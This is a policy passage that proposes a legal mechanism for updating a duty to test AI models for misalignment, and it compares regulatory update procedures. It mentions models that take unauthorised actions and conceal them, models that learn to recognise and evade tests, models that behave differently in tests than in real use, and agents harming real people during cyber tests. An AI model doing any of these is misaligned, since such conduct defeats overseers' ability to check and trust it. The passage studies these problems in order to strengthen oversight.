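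The EU also wants a global pact. Uuk reports that the EU renewed its efforts after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the US midterm elections, and that it is working through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that working with Congress would take time. A new Congress could pass domestic laws that make a pact easier, but the president would still negotiate any treaty, and the Senate would need a two-thirds majority to approve it.

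*Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a more automatic system. AI chips would contain a secure processor that enforces an agreed set of rules, such as requiring safety tests for large training runs. Several major states or groups of states would each have to sign any change. Each set of rules would expire after, for example, three months, and a chip without an update would then stop working or fall back to a restrictive basic mode.

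The expiry date makes everyone install the latest rules, but it would also let one approver threaten to shut down the whole industry by refusing to sign. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a majority of approvers extend the existing rules. With five approvers, a new rule would need all five signatures but an extension only three. If the approvers disagreed about a new rule, the old rules would stay in force only if a majority preferred them to no rules.

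Requiring every state to approve a change protects each one from rules aimed at its own industry, but it also lets the state least worried about AI decide how strict the rules are. The alternative is a supermajority, but major states would probably insist on enough votes to block changes. If a change needed seven of ten votes, a state would need four votes to block it. Aarne and Petrie also discuss a ratchet that allows rules only to become more permissive. It could suit a world that had paused advanced AI after a disaster and was cautiously restarting, but it would prevent governments from tightening the rules in response to new evidence of danger.

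The three proposals differ most in what happens when governments disagree:

| Proposal | Who could change the rules | Who would have to follow them | If governments disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish and Norwegian call | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Technology Stability Board, if it copies the Financial Stability Board | Members, by agreement | Nobody, until national regulators act | The old advice stands |
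| Rules built into chips | All approver states together | Everyone who uses the chips | The rules expire unless a majority extends them |

Rules enforced by chips would still depend on states not looking for a way around them. Aarne and Petrie model this as a choice between keeping an agreement, worth 1 to a state, and secretly breaking it to win a race. Breaking it pays only if

$$\text{value of winning} \times (1 - \text{chance of catastrophe}) \times \text{chance of winning} > 1$$

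If winning is worth 1.5 and an uncontrolled race has a 10% chance of catastrophe, a state would need more than a 74% chance of winning to gain by cheating. If winning is worth 2, a 56% chance is enough. Quick detection keeps the cheater's chance closer to 50%. In the model, losing to a rival is as bad as a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably prefer losing, which makes cheating more tempting than it is in the model.

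## A worked design for updating an alignment-testing duty

No mechanism tried so far does well on all six questions. In the table, (+) marks an answer that would suit a duty to test for misalignment and (−) marks one that would cause trouble. Unmarked answers could do either.

| Mechanism | Who decides? | On what evidence? | How fast? | In which direction? | If nobody acts? | How can firms influence it? |
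|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "State of the art" wording (EU AI Act) | The company, until the regulator disagrees (−) | Research that outsiders have checked (+) | Once the checking is done (+) | Both (+) | The duty keeps following the research (+) | They judge their own tests first (−) |
| Floor set by the best performers (US Clean Air Act) | The regulator, by a formula (+) | Results that firms report (−) | Reviews every eight years, often late (−) | Both (+) | The old floor stays (−) | The leader can understate its results (−) |
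| Frameworks that companies write (SB 53) | The company (−) | Its own tests (−) | Days (+) | Both, but mostly weaker when existing promises change (−) | The old promises stand | They write the rule (−) |
| Scheduled review (Article 112) | The Commission | News reports and a consultation (−) | 354 days, for no change (−) | Both (+) | The old rule stays (−) | Comments |
| Expiry date | Whoever can renew | A new trial, if renewal requires one (+) | On a fixed date (+) | Depends on what expires | The rule, exemption or power ends | They can block a renewal cheaply (−) |
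| Delegated act | The Commission, subject to a veto (+) | Expert advice | Five to nine months | Both (+) | The old rule stays (−) | Lobbying and lawsuits |
| Advice that the regulator must answer (US air committee) | The regulator, with reasons (+) | All the published science (+) | Six years for fine particles (−) | Both (+) | The advice waits (−) | Pressure over who sits on the committee (−) |
| Adjustment (Montreal Protocol) | Governments, by two-thirds (+) | Expert panels (+) | About 14 months (−) | Both (+) | The agreed schedule continues (+) | Engineers on panels, exemptions |

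In four of the eight rows, a test that no longer worked would stay in force if nobody acted. The design below is meant to prevent this. It was created for this reference and is not an existing law or a published proposal. All its numbers are suggestions.

American toxicology has a working model for one part of the design, a list of accepted tests. Under the *ICCVAM Authorization Act of 2000*, a committee of federal agencies evaluates new ways to test whether chemicals are poisonous and recommends the good ones to agencies, which make the final decision. An agency must find a test valid for its purpose before requiring it, and has 180 days to review a recommendation, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. Members of the public can propose tests, and the committee publishes the agencies' replies to its recommendations, according to the National Toxicology Program.

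### The draft

The duty is to test whether a model takes unauthorised actions and conceals them. For example, an AI agent might switch off a log before downloading files it has no permission to use.

| Part | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| Fixed core, which only the legislature can change | A developer must test for unauthorised actions and concealment before its own staff use the model for real work, before release, and every six months afterwards. It must investigate whatever the tests flag and report all results, including any sign that a test has stopped working. |
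| List of accepted tests, which the regulator can change | The list has a group of staged tests and a group of checks on real use. Developers must use at least one of each. An entry expires after 12 months unless a new trial confirms it. |
| Ratchet | A new test may replace an old one only if it catches at least as large a share of planted failures as the old one did when the regulator accepted it. |
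| Public laboratory | It runs the trials with a secret set of planted failures and repeats them on each new generation of models. A fixed levy on developers pays for it, and a research council distributes the money. |
| Expert panel | The research council appoints 12 members for single four-year terms, and three leave each year. Members may have no ties to developers and may not judge their own tests. The panel publishes findings on the trials by a majority of members without a conflict. |
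| Time limit | The regulator has three months to adopt a finding, adopt a different rule or publish its reasons for refusing. If it does none of these, the finding becomes the rule. |
| Veto | Parliament or the Council has two months to object. |
| Transition | Companies have three months to comply. |
| Exemption | A developer can get a public exemption from one test for six months. To renew it, the developer must prove its case again. |

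An American version would need a different veto, because a single chamber of Congress can't block a rule.

Testing starts before internal use because some dangers arise before then. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

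The list has two groups because staged tests can't provide all the evidence needed. In *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), Apollo Research sets out four claims a developer should be able to make: training gave the model no incentive to subvert its developers, strong tests found no tendency to do so, the model never attempted it during internal use, and the developer would detect any reasoning towards subversion. Staged tests mainly support the claim about tendencies, while the claim about internal use requires records of that use. OpenAI already combines fixed tests with monitoring and adversarial audits, according to its *How we measure alignment* (2026).

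OpenAI's deployment simulation is a candidate for the real-use group. The company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's replies, has the new model write its own, and counts the bad ones. After release, it can compare this forecast with the new model's actual behaviour. However, the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, according to *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026). A model that handled 100 million messages a day could misbehave almost 500 times a day without reaching that rate. The method works best with production data, which outside evaluators often can't get, as OpenAI acknowledged in a post reproduced in PulseAugur's *OpenAI unveils deployment simulation to predict AI model behavior*.

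The statute should therefore guarantee the laboratory's access to models and records. Voluntary access lets the company decide too much. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes them but says they fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, lists the terms of its six-week pilot in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI approves the assessors, decides whether they get further access, and can request redactions. Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused, so the terms are reasonable for a first attempt, but they would not be reasonable for a laboratory whose results can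 change the law.

### Evidence for each step

Each test on the list stands at one of three steps, which follow the sequence from disclosure to pass marks and leave out proof.

| Step | What developers must do | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Say whether they use the test and what it found | An outside group has reproduced the method |
| Run | Run the test and investigate every flag | It catches at least 75% of 200 or more planted failures of several kinds and flags no more than 5% of 200 or more sound models, and two outside groups get similar results |
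| Pass | Keep a model that fails out of use until a slower audit clears it | It catches at least 85% of 400 or more planted failures, even at the low end of the plausible range, and its results barely change when testers tell the model that it is in a test |

A test that caught 360 of 400 planted failures would have an estimated detection rate of 90%, with a plausible range of about 87% to 93%, so it would meet the detection requirement for a pass mark. The best tool in AuditBench, at 58%, would not even reach the "run" step. If the law took effect today, the list would probably contain only tests at the "report" step. Until a test moves up, each developer would choose its own test, let the laboratory measure the test's detection rate, and publish the result.

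If an accepted test scores below 75% in a later trial, the regulator must suspend it within two weeks. Developers may then no longer cite a pass as proof, but they must keep investigating flags. A suspension takes effect at once and ends if Parliament or the Council objects. The EU's 2011 law on food labelling has a similar urgency procedure for some delegated acts.

### From a finding to a binding rule

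The timeline starts when the panel publishes a finding that a test has earned a higher step.

| Month | What happens | If the responsible body does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The panel publishes its finding and the trial results | |
| 1 | The regulator publishes a draft rule, and anyone can comment for four weeks | The panel's text serves as the draft |
| 2 | The regulator consults national experts and revises the draft | The draft stays as it is |
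| 3 | The regulator adopts a rule or publishes its reasons for refusing | The panel's finding becomes the rule |
| 4 | Parliament and the Council examine the rule | |
| 5 | The period for objections ends | The rule enters into force |
| 6–7 | Developers set up the test, and the laboratory helps them check that it works | |
| 8 | The rule binds developers | The regulator can fine them |

The trial might take three months, so developers would have to change their behaviour about 11 months after someone first submitted the test. That is slow compared with the pace of AI development. But most of the time goes on the comment period, the veto period and preparation, and cutting any of them would make mistakes more likely.

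### A better test appears

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff used a new long-running model internally and saw failures that the company's tests had not covered. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access and built new tests from the incidents. According to OpenAI, models that improved on those tests also behaved more safely in real use.

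Suppose somebody submits such a test and it catches 170 of 200 planted failures, while the accepted test catches 150. The accepted test stays in force for up to eight months after the panel's finding, though developers could adopt the better one sooner. If nobody acts, the accepted test expires within 12 months of its last trial unless another trial confirms it.

The design fails if the inventor keeps the test secret. The fixed core requires developers to report all their test results, but the regulator could punish a concealed result only if it learned the test existed. The regulated fee suggested for inventors under an adjustment procedure would reduce the temptation to keep it secret. The trial could also miss the improvement if the laboratory planted its failures before the summer, because none would resemble the new failures and the new test might score no better than the old. The laboratory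 should therefore add failures from reported incidents to its set every year.

### Models learn to recognise the test

Suppose an accepted test once caught 90% of planted failures and now catches 30%, because models have learned to recognise it. The laboratory's next trial reveals the drop, and the regulator suspends the test. Developers must use another staged test, or one of their own that the laboratory has measured, and continue their checks on real use. If the laboratory never runs the trial, the test's entry expires within a year. That interval is not demanding, since Google DeepMind promises an update at least once a year in its own framework, according to the text quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

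The trial could give false reassurance if the laboratory planted its failures in older models that can't recognise the test. The figure on the list might then stay at 90% while the newest models evade the test. To avoid this, the laboratory would have to plant failures in the newest models, which is expensive and intrusive because it means training copies of them on the developer's own computers.

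The laboratory should also compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use, since it can behave better or worse in tests. Hsu and Arnesen found the largest gaps in models that most often misstated what a test was for. OpenAI has started to track this gap, so the regulator could ask the laboratory to report it.

A test may also become too dangerous to run. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after AI agents acted against real people during one of its cybersecurity tests, as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By October it had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs the tests, and could resume most of its evaluations. The draft needs a separate safety pause for such cases, because a dangerous test may still be accurate.

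### The regulator does nothing

The regulator may have too few staff, which is already a concern at the AI Office. The European Union's July amendment entitles the Office to "adequate resources", but leaves the amount to the normal budget procedure.

The same amendment contains a weaker version of the draft's time limit. When a national authority asks the Office to look into certain AI systems, the Office has four months to announce that it will use its powers or explain why it won't. Missing that deadline has no automatic consequence, whereas under the draft, the panel's finding becomes the rule after three months without a response, subject to the veto.

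A regulator could avoid this by publishing a page of vague reasons every time. The statute should therefore require the reasons to address the trial's figures, and let outsiders ask a court to send inadequate reasons back to the regulator. The design has no good answer to inaction earlier in the process. If the research council appoints nobody to the panel, or the government underfunds the laboratory, there is no finding and the deadline never starts to run. The accepted tests would then expire one by one. The duty would remain in law, but each developer would have to rely on its own test, which no public body had measured. Letting accredited outside evaluators measure these tests would help, though companies would then probably pay the evaluators.

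### The largest firms ask for a weaker floor

Suppose the six largest developers ask the regulator to accept tests that catch 60% of planted failures instead of 75%. If 20 of 1,000 released models were dangerous, the lower standard would let 8 through instead of 5.

The companies could argue that the rule exceeds what the legislature intended. Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, saying it would "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. They could also point to competitors elsewhere. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) reports that Anthropic allows for lower safeguards if a rival passes a capability threshold without them.

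By default, nothing changes. The companies would have to show the panel why 60% is enough, and the regulator would publish the request. Even if the regulator agreed, the ratchet would stop a weaker test from replacing the current one.

Developers could more easily avoid a test by getting an exemption. If all six got one for the same test, the effect would be the same as abolishing the test. The regulator should therefore exempt no more than a quarter of the developers under the duty at once, and treat any further requests as a proposal to change the list. Companies can also lobby the legislature to amend the fixed core. The design forces that argument into public view, but it can't prevent the lobbying and probably shouldn't, since an elected legislature is entitled to change its mind.

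### Whether a ratchet locks in a bad test

The ratchet in the draft has a serious fault. Suppose a test caught 90% when it entered the list but now catches only 30%, and a new test catches 80%. The ratchet bars the new test because 80 is less than 90, so the regulator would have to leave the list without a staged test even though a good one was available.

The comparison should instead use one trial on current models, in which the new test must do at least as well as the old one. The 75% floor stays, so a failing old test can't lower the standard. If the floor becomes unrealistic, for instance because models get better at evading every known test, the regulator should move all of the tests down to the "report" step and publish their detection rates, instead of lowering the floor and calling the results adequate.

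The fixed core also limits how far companies could weaken the rule whenever the list is up for revision, because the regulator can change any test but can't end the duty to test.

### Whether automatic tightening escapes democratic control

Under the draft, a text written by unelected experts gains legal force if the regulator stays silent. The legislature would have chosen that default, but without knowing which tests it was approving. The Montreal Protocol's first CFC cuts also took effect without a further vote, but governments had agreed on the size of those cuts in advance. The veto is a weak safeguard, since a delegated act is much harder to stop than a new law. A regulator could also stay silent to let an unpopular rule through without taking the blame.

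The objection holds, so a missed deadline should have less effect. If the regulator misses the deadline, developers must run the test and investigate flags for 12 months, after which the requirement lapses unless the regulator confirms it. A pass mark can keep a model off the market, so the regulator should always have to approve one. These limits make the design less effective if the regulator stays inactive for more than a year.

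In the EU, the power to adopt delegated acts belongs to the Commission, so the legislature would have to write the temporary effect into the law itself, and a company might still challenge it. In the United States, the ruling in *Consumers' Research* relied on the agency making the final decision, so a statute would be safer if the agency's silence led to a court order to decide within 30 days.

### Whether frequent changes hurt smaller firms

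A new test costs a small company almost as much to set up as a large one. If the list of required tests changes twice a year and each change costs €400,000, a developer with €50 million in annual revenue spends 1.6% of it on changes alone. For a developer with €50 billion, the share is 0.0016%.

The size of this problem depends on which developers the duty covers. It would barely arise under SB 53, whose main duties apply only to companies with high revenue. The EU's compute threshold has no revenue test, so it can cover small developers too.

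The design can reduce costs for smaller developers without giving them an easier test. New tests should take effect for them only on 1 January or 1 July, whichever comes first after month 8, so that they never face more than two start dates a year. The laboratory should also run the tests for them at a reduced fee. The AI Act's high-risk rules already scale some paperwork to a company's size while keeping the same level of protection. Suspensions should still apply to everyone at once, because a test that no longer works is no more informative when a small company runs it. The drawback is a delay of up to six months in applying new tests to models that may be as dangerous as those of the largest firms.

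### Whether an official test crowds out better research

Once a test is on the list, developers have a reason to train their models to pass it, and little reason to pay for one that might find more faults. Researchers may also refine the official test because companies will buy the improved version.

Toxicology suggests that official acceptance of a test doesn't stop its improvement but may slow it. In 1999 the American committee recommended a test on mice for chemicals that cause skin allergies. The Rose Sheet's *ICCVAM* reports that the committee later recommended an updated version that uses 20% fewer animals and a reduced one that can use 40% fewer than the standard test. These changes took about a decade. Alignment tests can't wait that long for updates, because AI models may learn to recognise them.

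The design should therefore let a developer substitute its own test for a listed one if the laboratory finds that the substitute does at least as well in the same trial. A developer with a better method could then use it without waiting for the list to change. The law should also reserve a fixed share of the levy, perhaps a fifth, for methods that work differently from those on the list. Some of these will score badly on planted failures because they look for faults nobody has thought to plant, and the research council should be able to keep funding them anyway.
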